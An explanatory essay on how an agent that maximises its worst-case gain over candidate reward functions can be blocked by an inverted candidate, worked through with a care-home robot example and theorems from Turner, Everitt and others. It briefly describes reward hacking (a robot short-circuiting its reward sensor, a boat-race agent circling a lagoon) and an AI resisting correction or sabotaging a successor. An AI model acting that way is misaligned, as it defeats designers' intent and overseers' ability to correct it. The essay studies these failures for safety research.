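# How one extreme candidate reward can block an agent that maximises the worst case

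## Candidate rewards and the rule of maximising the worst case

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an artificial agent can bring about, and the agent looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Designers rarely manage to write a reward function that matches what they want in every situation, so some AI safety researchers have proposed agents that remain unsure which reward function is right. Such an agent keeps a set of candidate rewards and has to act before anyone has settled which one is correct. One cautious rule is to score each course of action by its lowest result across the set, then choose the one whose lowest result is highest. This guards against confidently pursuing a wrong goal. However, it also lets any one candidate, however far-fetched, block an action by giving it a low enough score, and in bad cases the agent can do nothing but wait.

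### How training data leave the reward open

Most everyday concepts are bundles of features that usually occur together. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use death as their example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain went along with it. With modern medicine, a patient whose heart has stopped may be up and about the next day, so a police AI with the old definition would wrongly arrest heart transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of breakdown model splintering. The features behind a label stop occurring together, and the label no longer applies so well. They call the repair concept extrapolation, which means extending the concept to the new setting while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

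Training data may show a learning agent the features only in combination. In the platform game CoinRun, agents earn reward for reaching a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are therefore equal-fit candidates, meaning that they explain the available evidence equally well and differ only in new situations. Franklin and colleagues report that when researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents tended to ignore it and go straight to the right.

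Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of that primer, gives a more worrying case in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. An AI learns from videos of happy people, and from videos of sad people with a lower reward. The designers intend the reward to be "make humans happy", but "make videos of happy humans" fits the same data, and a powerful agent that pursued it would fill the universe with videos. Armstrong thinks the video reading fits the training data best, because the data contain only videos. He ranks the reading about actual humans somewhat lower in probability, simplicity or fit, but far above readings about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he believes this strongly but has not proven it.

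Reward functions that people write by hand leave the same gap. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her test terrain has no lava, so her reward function ignores lava. One that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the robot should treat the two as equally likely, whichever she wrote down. On this view, the written reward function is evidence about what the designer wants, and the robot should plan cautiously wherever the reward functions consistent with that evidence disagree.

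Candidates are harder to count than these pairs suggest. Armstrong described to AXRP a simple classification task in which each image shows one handwritten digit above another. Images of two zeros are labelled "zero" and images of two ones are labelled "one". A person sees two possible rules, one for the top digit and one for the bottom digit, but a classifier could also succeed by using any curve of any digit. Which of these hundreds of rules are worth telling apart depends on the unlabelled images that the system receives later. A zero above a one separates the top-digit rule from the bottom-digit rule, while an image spliced from half-digits separates rules based on other features.

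Standard training returns a single model and doesn't reveal other models that fit the same data. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a way to find such alternatives for classifiers. After training a first model, the researchers train a second one that fits the same labelled data but disagrees with the first as much as possible on inputs from a different distribution. If there are only two labels, complete disagreement means giving the opposite answer on every new input. A similar search over rewards could plausibly find near-inverted candidates, which rank most policies in roughly the reverse order of the intended reward.

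Such candidates can be consistent with all past evidence. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Armstrong the example of a candidate that rewards a high balance in Filan's bank account until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low balance from then on. Armstrong replied that one should basically ignore reversals for which there is no evidence. But he also thinks one of the bigger challenges is having the right extrapolation among the candidates at all. That is a reason to include many candidates, which also brings in more strange ones.

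### Gain over a baseline

A policy maps each time step and state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. The expected reward of a policy π under candidate *R*ᵢ is the average total that the policy would collect if *R*ᵢ were the right reward:

$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_i(s_t)\right]$$

Here *s*ₜ is the state at step *t* and *H* is the number of steps. To compare policies, the agent also needs a zero point. The baseline π₀ is the policy that serves as this zero point, usually doing nothing or continuing as before, and the gain of a policy is its expected reward under one candidate minus the baseline's expected reward under the same candidate:

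$$G_i(\pi) = V_i(\pi) - V_i(\pi_0)$$

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use this construction for a company or hospital that already has a working policy and will replace it only with one at least as good. They assume that the reward is known but that how the world responds to actions is uncertain, and they say that extending the approach to estimated rewards is straightforward.

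Petrik and colleagues subtract the baseline's score from the new policy's score under the same candidate, so the baseline always scores exactly 0 against itself. An older test compared the new policy's lowest score across candidates with the baseline's highest. If one candidate gives the baseline 10 and another gives it 2, the baseline fails that test against itself, because 2 is less than 10.

### The maxmin rule

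The maxmin rule selects the policy whose lowest gain across the candidate set is highest:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_i\ G_i(\pi)$$

The agent can always choose the baseline, which always scores 0, so the lowest gain of the policy it selects is never negative. If the set contains the intended reward, the agent therefore does at least as well by that reward as it would have done by following the baseline, and it doesn't need to identify which candidate is the intended one. The guarantee no longer holds if the intended reward is missing from the set.

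The classic statement of the rule comes from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People can win $100 by naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They are indifferent between black and red in either urn, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B explains these preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have too little information to form one, so they consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. If every mixture is possible, a bet on urn B is worth $0 in the worst case, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

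In their notation, an act *f* has the value

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP$$

where *u* is a utility function and *C* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over states of the world. They prove that a person's preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy five assumptions. The distinctive ones are uncertainty aversion, by which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either, and certainty-independence, by which mixing two acts with the same constant outcome never changes their order. They also tie the result to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 called the minimax solution generally reasonable where a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

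To move from urns to rewards, let each candidate be a state of the world and let the utility of a policy in state *i* be its gain *G*ᵢ(π). Suppose that *C* contains every distribution over the candidates. A weighted average of gains cannot be lower than the smallest gain, and it equals the smallest gain when all the weight is on the worst candidate. The minimum over distributions is therefore the minimum over candidates. So the maxmin rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula for an agent with no idea how likely each candidate is. An engineer cannot use their theorem to decide which candidates belong in the set, because *C* is derived from the preferences of whoever is choosing.

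Recent work on learning agents uses the same form. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) computes each policy's lowest expected value over a set of hypotheses and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. With a single hypothesis, this reduces to maximising ordinary expected value. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists both worst-case maximisation and comparison with the features of a baseline as ways to plan cautiously over sampled rewards. Armstrong has tentatively suggested a less strict method, which adds up the logarithms of the candidate rewards.

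### A worked example with four policies

Suppose that a robot in a care home has learnt its task from videos of contented residents. It can Wait (the baseline), Tidy the common room, Help residents with what they ask for, or Stage cheerful scenes for the camera, which leaves the residents worse off. It has three candidate rewards. R1 rewards people being content, which is what the designers intended. R2 rewards people looking content on video. R3 is nearly the inverse of R1, so contentment mostly counts against a policy. Each candidate also has a plausibility, a weight based on its prior probability and its fit to the evidence. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

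| Policy | Gain under R1 (plausibility 0.60) | Gain under R2 (plausibility 0.38) | Gain under R3 (plausibility 0.02) | Lowest gain, R1 and R2 only | Lowest gain, all three | Plausibility-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Help | 6 | 5 | −4 | 5 | −4 | 5.42 |
| Stage | −3 | 12 | −6 | −3 | −6 | 2.64 |

With four policies, R3 only roughly inverts R1 and R2. It nearly reverses the order under R2, but it conflicts with R1 mainly by making Help, the best policy under R1, a loss.

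If R1 and R2 are the only candidates, the maxmin rule picks Help, whose lowest gain is 5. It rejects Stage, which would gain 12 under R2, because Stage would gain −3 under R1. The rule is meant to exclude actions like Stage, which would leave the residents worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

Adding R3 lowers the minimum gain of Help from 5 to −4. Tidy now has the highest minimum, at 0.5, so the robot straightens cushions instead of helping the residents. The low score under R3 rules out Help, however large its gains under R1 and R2. This is a mild form of paralysis, in which the best choice under the rule is the baseline or an action of almost no consequence. If Tidy's gain under R3 were also slightly negative, the rule would pick Wait.

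Randomising does not make Help preferable to Tidy under the maxmin rule, although a lottery over policies can sometimes improve the worst case by hedging between candidates. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a case with uncertain rewards in which the best policy plays one action exactly half the time. In the care home, with only R1 and R2 as candidates, a lottery that picks Help with probability 15/16 and Stage with probability 1/16 would gain about 5.44 under both, slightly more than the 5 that Help guarantees. Once R3 is in the set, no lottery can have a better worst case than Tidy, since no policy gains more than 0.5 under R3.

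Minimax regret, a different worst-case criterion, would still pick Help. It measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each candidate, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish it from their own rule, and *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines it for a finite set of decision problems that may differ in their rewards. The largest shortfall of Help is 7, under R2, against 9 for Stage, 11 for Tidy and 12 for Wait. However, minimax regret does not solve the problem in general, because it would pick Tidy if the gains under R3 were three times as large.

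The plausibility-weighted average also picks Help, at 0.60 × 6 + 0.38 × 5 + 0.02 × (−4) = 5.42. R3 subtracts only 0.08. The reason to prefer the minimum is that the average's choice depends on the weights. If Armstrong is right that the video reading fits the data better, the plausibilities of R1 and R2 might well be swapped. Help would then average 5.20 and Stage 5.94, so the robot would stage cheerful scenes. With the plausibility of R3 held at 0.02, the average favours Stage once the plausibility of R2 passes about 0.55. An agent that took the minimum over R1 and R2 would avoid Stage at any weights.

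Maxmin rejects both Help and Stage because each gets a low score from a single candidate reward. That candidate has a plausibility of 0.60 in one case and 0.02 in the other, but the maxmin formula does not include plausibility.

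## How an inverted candidate makes doing nothing the best choice

The care-home robot ended up tidying because of a candidate that only roughly inverted the intended reward. If that candidate had been an exact inverse, no action would have had a better worst case than waiting, whatever other candidates were in the set.

### A reward and its exact inverse

Let −*R* be the reward function that gives every situation the same number as *R* with the opposite sign. A policy that gains 6 under *R* then gains −6 under −*R*, and if both are in the candidate set, the policy's lowest gain across the two is

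$$\min\{G_R(\pi),\ -G_R(\pi)\} = -\,|G_R(\pi)|$$

This is never above 0, and the baseline always scores 0, so no policy beats the baseline. Only policies that make no difference under *R* tie with it.

With R1 and its inverse as the candidates, Tidy has a lowest gain of −1, Stage −3 and Help −6. Help comes last because it does the most good under the intended reward, and so the most damage under the inverse. Adding more candidates can't make Help better than waiting, because adding to a set never raises its minimum. Randomising doesn't change the result either, because a lottery's gain is an average of gains and the formula above applies to that average too. The inverse has the same effect on a smaller scale. Under −*R*/100, Help would score −0.06, which is still worse than waiting.

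Exact inverses can arise when an agent learns what people want by watching them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that −*R* can explain a person's behaviour about as simply as *R* can, if we assume the person acts against their own preferences.

Some AI safety researchers have accepted that an AI designed to have little impact on the world might do nothing. They propose applying the maxmin rule to a set of utility functions, with immediate shutdown as the baseline. If the set contains both a function and its negative, the AI might be unable to do anything except shut down, but it would not lower the expected value of any function in the set.

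That guarantee concerns expected values, so it depends on what the AI knows. Suppose the AI cannot tell which of two equally likely worlds it is in. In one world, a plan gains 10 under R1 and loses 8 under R2. In the other, the figures are swapped. The plan's expected gain is 1 under both rewards, so the AI goes ahead. But people who know which world they live in can see that the plan will lose 8 under one of the rewards. To avoid this, the AI would need all the information that people have, and nobody expects to be able to write all of that down.

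A variant of the proposal adds a small multiple ε of one favoured utility function to the minimum, to give the AI some reason to act. This doesn't help against an exact inverse unless ε exceeds 1. If the favoured function is *R*, a policy with a positive gain *g* scores ε*g* − *g*, which is negative when ε is below 1.

### A general test for paralysis

A candidate set can make the baseline the best choice without containing an exact inverse. To see when this happens, give each candidate *R*ᵢ a weight *w*ᵢ, with no negative weights and a total of 1. The weighted sum of the candidates is itself a reward function, and a policy's gain under this mixture is the weighted sum of its gains. If there are finitely many candidates and the agent may randomise, the baseline is a best choice under the maxmin rule exactly when some set of weights satisfies

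$$\sum_i w_i\, G_i(\pi) \le 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Some mixture of the candidates gives an ordinary reward-maximising agent no reason to leave the baseline. If *R* and −*R* are each weighted by one half, the mixture is 0 everywhere, so the baseline is as good as anything else.

Such weights are sufficient because a policy's lowest gain cannot exceed a weighted average of its gains. If the average is at most 0, the lowest gain is too.

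The converse needs a theorem from game theory. It applies to a game in which the agent picks a policy, an opponent picks a candidate, and the agent receives from the opponent the policy's gain under that candidate. With finitely many states, actions and time steps, there are finitely many policies that don't randomise. We can treat a randomised policy as a lottery over these, so the game is finite. According to IEEE's *Minimax techniques*, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss has a pair of strategies, possibly randomised, at which neither player can do better by switching alone.

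Let *v* be the agent's average payoff at that pair. The opponent's strategy assigns a probability to each candidate, and these probabilities can serve as the weights. Since the agent cannot do better by switching strategies, no policy has a weighted gain above *v*. Since the opponent cannot do better by switching either, the agent's strategy gains at least *v* under every candidate. If the baseline is a best choice under the maxmin rule, no strategy can guarantee the agent more than 0, so *v* is at most 0 and the opponent's weights satisfy the condition.

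In the care home, suppose that Tidy's gain under R3 is −0.5 instead of 0.5. Weights of 1/3 on R1, 0 on R2 and 2/3 on R3 prove that Wait is now best:

| Policy | Gain under R1 | Gain under R3 | Gain under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Help | 6 | −4 | −0.67 |
| Stage | −3 | −6 | −5 |

R3 alone would prove the same thing, because every action except Wait now loses under R3. The mixture is more informative because it gives R3 the smallest weight that works. Tidy gains 1 under both R1 and R2, so a robot that maximised a weighted average would prefer Tidy to Wait unless it gave R3 at least 2/3 of the weight. The plausibility of R3 is 0.02, so the maxmin robot acts as if R3 were more than thirty times as likely as the evidence suggests.

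### Moderate candidates that block everything together

In that example, one candidate blocked every useful action. A set of candidates can also do this even if no member would do so alone and no two members are close to being inverses.

Suppose the robot can spend time with three residents, Ada, Ben and Cleo, and has one candidate reward for each. Under Ada's candidate, an hour with Ada is worth 2 and an hour with either of the others is worth −1, perhaps because Ada gets lonely when the robot is elsewhere. The candidates for Ben and Cleo work in the same way. An hour with any resident therefore scores 2 under one candidate and −1 under each of the other two, which adds up to 0. Any timetable's scores also add up to 0, so if the robot gains under one candidate, it must lose under another. Dividing its time equally gives the best worst case, but this scores 0 under all three candidates and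 only ties with waiting. Weights of one third each satisfy the mixture condition.

With any two of these candidates, the robot would still have something useful to do. If the set contained only Ada's and Ben's, it could spend an hour with each person and gain 1 under both candidates. But that timetable loses 2 under Cleo's candidate, so adding Cleo's rules it out.

All three rewards are linear, meaning each is a weighted sum of measurable features, here the hours spent with each resident. We can picture a linear reward as an arrow whose coordinates are its weights. Identical rewards point the same way, exact inverses point in opposite directions, and the three rewards in this example lie in a plane with 120 degrees between each pair.

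With more features, the candidates can be even less opposed to one another. In *n* dimensions, *n* + 1 arrows of equal length can point in evenly spaced directions and add up to zero, and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/*n*. With 100 features, 101 rewards can be about 90.6 degrees apart. Any two are almost unrelated, so an agent with only those two could do well on both, but with all 101 it can do no better than the baseline. An engineer who only checked pairs of candidates for inverses would therefore miss the problem.

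### How close to an inverse is close enough

The angle between two linear rewards also gives a measure of near-inversion. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be two reward arrows of length 1, separated by an angle θ. Let *d* be the change that a policy makes to the expected total of each feature, compared with the baseline. The policy's gain under each reward is then the dot product *u*₁ · *d* or *u*₂ · *d*. Suppose that the agent can bring about any change of length 1 or less, so that the reachable changes form a unit ball. The lower of two gains cannot exceed their average, so

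$$\min(u_1 \cdot d,\ u_2 \cdot d)\ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1 + u_2)\cdot d\ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u_1 + u_2 \rVert = \cos(\theta/2)$$

The agent reaches this limit by making a change of length 1 in the direction halfway between the two arrows. With only one candidate, it could gain 1.

| Angle between the rewards | Best guaranteed gain | Share of directions that gain under both |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 50% |
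| 90° | 0.71 | 25% |
| 120° | 0.50 | 17% |
| 150° | 0.26 | 8% |
| 170° | 0.09 | 3% |
| 180° | 0 | 0% |

When two rewards are unrelated, at 90 degrees, the agent can still get 71% of what it could gain if it knew which was right. Most of the loss comes in the last part of the range, but there is no sudden drop just before 180 degrees. Each degree short of exact inversion adds a little under one percentage point to what the agent can get.

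For larger sets, the guaranteed gain is the length of the shortest arrow that any weighted mixture of the candidates can produce. For two unit arrows separated by an angle θ, the equally weighted mixture is the shortest, with length cos(θ/2). For three arrows 120 degrees apart, the guaranteed gain is 0.

### Why the robot tidies instead of waiting

If the agent can make changes in every direction, a single near-inverse never stops it completely. A narrow range of changes always increases both rewards, and under the maxmin rule the agent chooses the best of them, however small the gain. R1 and R3 conflict over residents' contentment, but the robot tidied in the original example because both rewarded a tidy room.

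Strict inaction is harder to produce, because the mixture condition has to hold against every policy the agent could choose. It fails if even one policy gains slightly under every candidate. A robot with thousands of possible actions will usually have such a policy, such as straightening a cushion, but a robot with only four policies may well have none, as happened when Tidy's gain under R3 became −0.5. When two rewards are 170 degrees apart, only about one direction in 36 gains under both, so a short list of policies can easily include none of them.

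An action that is worth little under the candidates can still have large effects. In the unit-ball example at 170 degrees, the agent makes the largest change it can, of length 1, to gain 0.09. The gain is small because the change is almost at right angles to both rewards. It lies entirely along the component they share, which has a weight of only 0.09 in each. The maxmin rule doesn't penalise a change for being large. If the change has side effects that people care about but no candidate covers, the agent could do real harm while gaining slightly under every candidate.

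### Bewley's rule for leaving the status quo

Economists have studied people who stay put for a similar reason. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002; first circulated in 1986) describes a decision maker who has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. They prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set, so they cannot rank many pairs of options. Bewley's "inertia assumption" is that the person keeps to the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

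Suppose someone thinks the probability of an event could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If a ticket pays $1 when the event happens, they would buy it for less than 40 cents and sell it for more than 60 cents. At any price in between, they do neither. Bewley thinks this could explain why people rarely bet on their disagreements and why many kinds of insurance don't exist.

With candidate rewards in place of probability distributions, Bewley's rule is to leave the baseline only for a policy that gains under every candidate. With finitely many candidates, a policy does this exactly when its lowest gain is above 0. Bewley's rule and the maxmin rule therefore agree on when there is a reason to leave the baseline, and a near-inverted candidate can block actions equally under both.

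However, the two rules differ in which policy the agent may choose once it leaves the baseline. In the original example, the maxmin rule selects Tidy, which gains 1, 1 and 0.5 under R1, R2 and R3. Bewley allows any policy that beats the baseline under every candidate, as long as no other policy does better still under every candidate. The robot could therefore Help with probability 0.1 and Tidy otherwise, for gains of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.05, which is slightly better than Tidy by the intended reward. If it helped with probability 1/9 or more, it would no longer gain anything under R3, so Bewley's rule would not allow that policy.

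Bewley claims only that rational people can show inertia, not that they must. He contrasts his theory with Gilboa and Schmeidler's, in which the status quo has no special role. Under his theory, two traders with uncertain incomes might refuse to insure each other even if their incomes were very different. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's, traders would maximise their lowest expected utility and so be keen to buy insurance. The maxmin rule for gains does give the status quo a special role, because it subtracts the baseline's score.

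Bewley's paper also has a counterpart to the mixture condition. In one proof, he shows that if no other plan beats a given plan under every distribution, the given plan is optimal under at least one of them. He derives this from a separation theorem, which guarantees a flat boundary between two convex sets that don't overlap.

### Turner's theorem on a reward and its inverse

It might seem that the fault lies with the maxmin rule, and that a less timid criterion would handle an inverse better. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a limit on how much better any criterion could do. His measure is proportional regret, the share of the attainable range that a policy gives up:

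$$\text{PropRegret}(\pi \mid R) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - V_R(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} V_R(\pi')}$$

Proportional regret under *R* is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. (Turner discounts future rewards, but the fraction is the same.) Multiplying *R* by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change proportional regret. Replacing *R* with −*R* swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy with a proportional regret of *x* under *R* has 1 − *x* under −*R*. One of these must be at least 1/2, so if the candidate set contains a reward and its inverse, on any scale, every policy has a worst-case proportional regret of at least 1/2.

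The theorem assumes that the agent's choices make some difference under *R*, and that the agent has no way to find out which reward is right. Turner shows that the theorem also applies when the agent knows only that reward values lie between two numbers *a* and *b*. The set of candidates then contains every reward function with values in that range, including a suitable pair of inverses, as long as the agent has a meaningful choice to make.

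The inverse limits what any policy can guarantee, but the maxmin robot chooses to do nothing because it measures losses against the baseline. In the care home, gains under R1 run from −3 for Stage to 6 for Help. Waiting gives up two-thirds of that range under R1 and one-third under its inverse. If the robot instead helped a quarter of the time and waited otherwise, it would gain 1.5 under R1, the midpoint of the range, and would give up exactly half under both rewards. A robot that minimised its worst-case proportional regret would therefore help some of the time, while the maxmin robot would wait.

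Turner's theorem no longer applies once designers remove every exact inverse from the set, but this may not help much. In the unit-ball example, the lowest achievable worst-case proportional regret for two rewards an angle θ apart is (1 − cos(θ/2))/2, which is 0.15 at 90 degrees, 0.37 at 150 and 0.46 at 170. Three rewards 120 degrees apart bring it back to one half, although no two are inverses.

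Another way out is to let someone correct the agent later. Suppose that a supervisor can switch the agent to the best policy for the true reward after *t* steps, and that until then the agent stays where it could return to its starting state within *k* steps. Turner proves that its worst-case proportional regret is then at most

$$1 - \gamma^{\,t+k}$$

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which rewards lose value with each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a correction after 10 steps and 5 steps to get back, the limit is 0.14 instead of one half. Turner regards the assumption of perfect correction as unrealistic, since the agent might resist or move out of the supervisor's reach. Correction also comes too late if the agent has to make an irreversible choice at the start.

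### Everitt's theorem on corrupted rewards

Turner's agent learns nothing about the true reward before the supervisor steps in. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a similar bound for an agent that sees a reward after every step but cannot be sure it is the true one. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. As far as the robot can tell, the false reading could equally be the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

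In Everitt and colleagues' model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent sees. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true situation from the start. They assume that every assignment of true rewards to states and every corruption function is possible. Under these assumptions, they prove that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy the agent could follow.

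The proof pairs each possible world with an inverted one. If a state's true reward is 0.9 in the first world, it is 0.1 in the second, but the second world's corruption function makes the observed reward the same in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Over 100 steps, its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100.

Suppose the best policy in the first world collects 90 and the worst collects 10. In the inverted world, the policy that collected 90 collects 10, and the one that collected 10 collects 90. A policy that collects 70 in the first world collects 30 in the inverted one, so its regrets are 20 and 60. Whatever the agent does, its two regrets add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more, which is half the regret of the worst policy in either world.

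Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to an agent that knows exactly how a person behaves and wants to maximise that person's reward. If the agent assumes nothing about how rational the person is, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, so the set of candidates still includes the inverse of each reward function.

The bound and the argument from *R* and −*R* both assume that the two worlds look identical to the agent, so it behaves the same way whichever reward is right. Even a weak signal can change the result. Suppose the care-home robot is choosing between R1 and its inverse, and receives a hint that is right 75% of the time. It could Help when the hint points to R1 and Stage when it points to the inverse. Its average gain would be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−3) = 3.75 if R1 is right, and 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−6) = 0.75 if the inverse is right. Both are positive, so waiting is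 no longer the best choice. However, the robot would then stage cheerful scenes a quarter of the time when R1 is right, so breaking the deadlock does not make the robot safe.

Everitt and colleagues get their positive results by assuming that the designers have made certain states safe, so that the agent sees the true reward there, and that only a limited number of the other states are corrupt. A safe state might be the laboratory where the designers built the agent. If the agent sees 0.9 in a safe state, the true reward there is 0.9, which rules out the inverted world where it is 0.1. But such assumptions don't guarantee good behaviour. The paper shows that agents which use Bayesian reasoning to weigh the possibilities can still suffer nearly the maximum regret, even when corruption is limited and the environment is easy to move around in.

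Another restriction would be to assume that the true reward is always within a small amount ε of the observed one. If every candidate in a set were that close to some reward *R* in every state, a policy's gain over *H* steps under any candidate would differ from its gain under *R* by at most 2ε*H*. A policy that gained more than this under *R* would gain under every candidate, so no candidate could block a large improvement. Everitt and colleagues considered this assumption natural but decided against it because all their examples violate it. In one example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game earned a high observed reward by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

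## How units and zero points decide which candidate has the veto

The last bound compared the rewards that different candidates give to the same state. That only makes sense if all the candidates use the same units and zero point, and reward functions have no natural units or zero. If a designer adds 10 to every policy's score under one candidate, or doubles every score, an agent that follows that candidate alone behaves exactly as before. But the maxmin rule compares scores across candidates, so these arbitrary choices can determine which candidate gives a policy its lowest score.

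### Adding a constant to one candidate

Adding a constant *c* to a reward at every step adds *cH* to the total of every policy over *H* steps, so the order of the policies stays the same. (This requires a fixed number of steps. If a robot could end its task early, a penalty at every step would give it a reason to stop.)

Suppose that the care-home robot takes the minimum over total expected rewards without subtracting the baseline's total, and that Wait earns 0 under all three candidates. The totals then equal the gains in the original example, and the robot tidies. Subtracting 20 from every total under R2, the video reward, gives Wait −20, Tidy −19, Help −15 and Stage −8. No policy scores below −6 under R1 or R3, so every policy's lowest score is now its score under R2. The robot therefore stages cheerful scenes, because Stage scores highest under R2.

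| Change to the totals | Candidate with the lowest score | Policy the robot picks |
|---|---|---|
| None | R3 for every policy except Wait, where all three tie | Tidy |
| Subtract 20 under R1 | R1 for every policy | Help |
| Subtract 20 under R2 | R2 for every policy | Stage |
| Subtract 20 under R3 | R3 for every policy | Tidy |
| Add 20 under R3 | R1 or R2, never R3 | Help |

None of these changes affects what any candidate prefers, yet between them they produce every policy except Wait. Subtracting the baseline's score removes the problem, because the constant appears in both terms and cancels:

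$$[V_i(\pi) + cH] - [V_i(\pi_0) + cH] = G_i(\pi)$$

### A different baseline gives a different veto

Gains depend on the baseline but not on offsets. So far, the baseline has been for the robot to wait. If the robot is already doing something useful, the designers might prefer to measure gains relative to that.

Suppose the robot already helps residents. Relative to Help, every other policy loses at least 5 under R1, so the robot keeps helping. Waiting and tidying both score higher than Help under R3, but that is no longer enough to stop the robot, because R1 now has a veto over stopping.

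This protects bad behaviour just as well. A robot that already stages cheerful scenes would lose at least 7 under R2 by switching to anything else, so it keeps staging them. Removing R3 from the set would not change this. In general, if the baseline is the best policy under even one candidate, the maxmin rule gives the agent no reason to leave it. *Inverse Reward Design* compares several reference points in experiments, but any choice of zero point favours some behaviour over others.

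A commenter raised a related worry about the proposal above to measure utility from immediate shutdown. Suppose one utility function in the set is a mistake, and the AI predicts that people will notice and build a new AI without it. The AI might then try to stop them, or to get the mistaken function put into the new AI. Another participant answered that the status quo already includes people building the new AI, so sabotaging the new AI would count as a loss under its utility function, and the maxmin rule would forbid it. This answer assumes that the new AI's utility function is in the original set.

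### Crowding out

The same commenter also worried that if one utility function always gave scores well below the others, the AI would devote its attention and resources to that one. The reply was that this wouldn't quite happen, because every function is set to 0 at the status quo. However, one function might be much harder to raise above 0 than the others, and more resources would go to it.

Suppose the robot has ten free hours to divide between two residents, Ada and Ben. One candidate reward is the number of hours it spends with Ada, and the other is the number it spends with Ben. This time, an hour with one resident subtracts nothing from the other's score. The maxmin rule makes the two scores equal, so each resident gets five hours.

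If Ben's candidate gave 0.1 per hour instead of 1, it would still favour the same policies, but the robot would have to spend ten times as long with Ben as with Ada to make the scores equal. Ben would get about 9.1 hours and Ada 0.9. At 0.01 per hour, Ben would get 9.9. The maxmin agent spends most of its time on the candidate with the smallest units because that candidate's score rises most slowly.

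When a policy loses under every candidate, the candidate with the largest units tends to give the lowest score. If there are two candidates and someone multiplies one candidate's rewards by 1,000, that candidate will probably determine the minimum. A designer can't reduce a doubtful candidate's influence simply by scaling it down, because its losses become less likely to determine the minimum but its gains become more likely to.

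The commenter suggested a rule that starts closer to a sum of the utility functions and moves toward the minimum as the AI's resources grow. Another participant wondered about a soft minimum, which also depends on the units.

### Rescaling never turns a loss into a gain

Multiplying a candidate reward by a positive number *a* turns each gain *G* into *aG*, which has the same sign. A policy that loses under R3 therefore loses under it in any units, so rescaling a finite set of candidates can't cause strict inaction or remove it.

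In the care home, rescaling R3 can't make the robot choose Help either. If we divide R3 by a thousand, Help's lowest gain rises from −4 to −0.004, but Tidy's is still higher, at 0.0005, so the robot still tidies. If we multiply R3 by ten instead, Help's lowest gain falls to −40 and Tidy's rises to 1, which now comes from R1 and R2.

A natural way to put candidates on the same scale is to divide each one by its range, the difference between the highest and lowest gains it gives any policy. The ranges in the original example are 9 for R1, 12 for R2 and 6.5 for R3.

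| Policy | R1 ÷ 9 | R2 ÷ 12 | R3 ÷ 6.5 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Help | 0.67 | 0.42 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| Stage | −0.33 | 1.00 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

The robot tidies, as before. Normalisation reduces crowding out, because it would restore the equal division between Ada and Ben whatever units someone had used. It doesn't remove an inverted candidate's veto, which comes from the sign of that candidate's scores.

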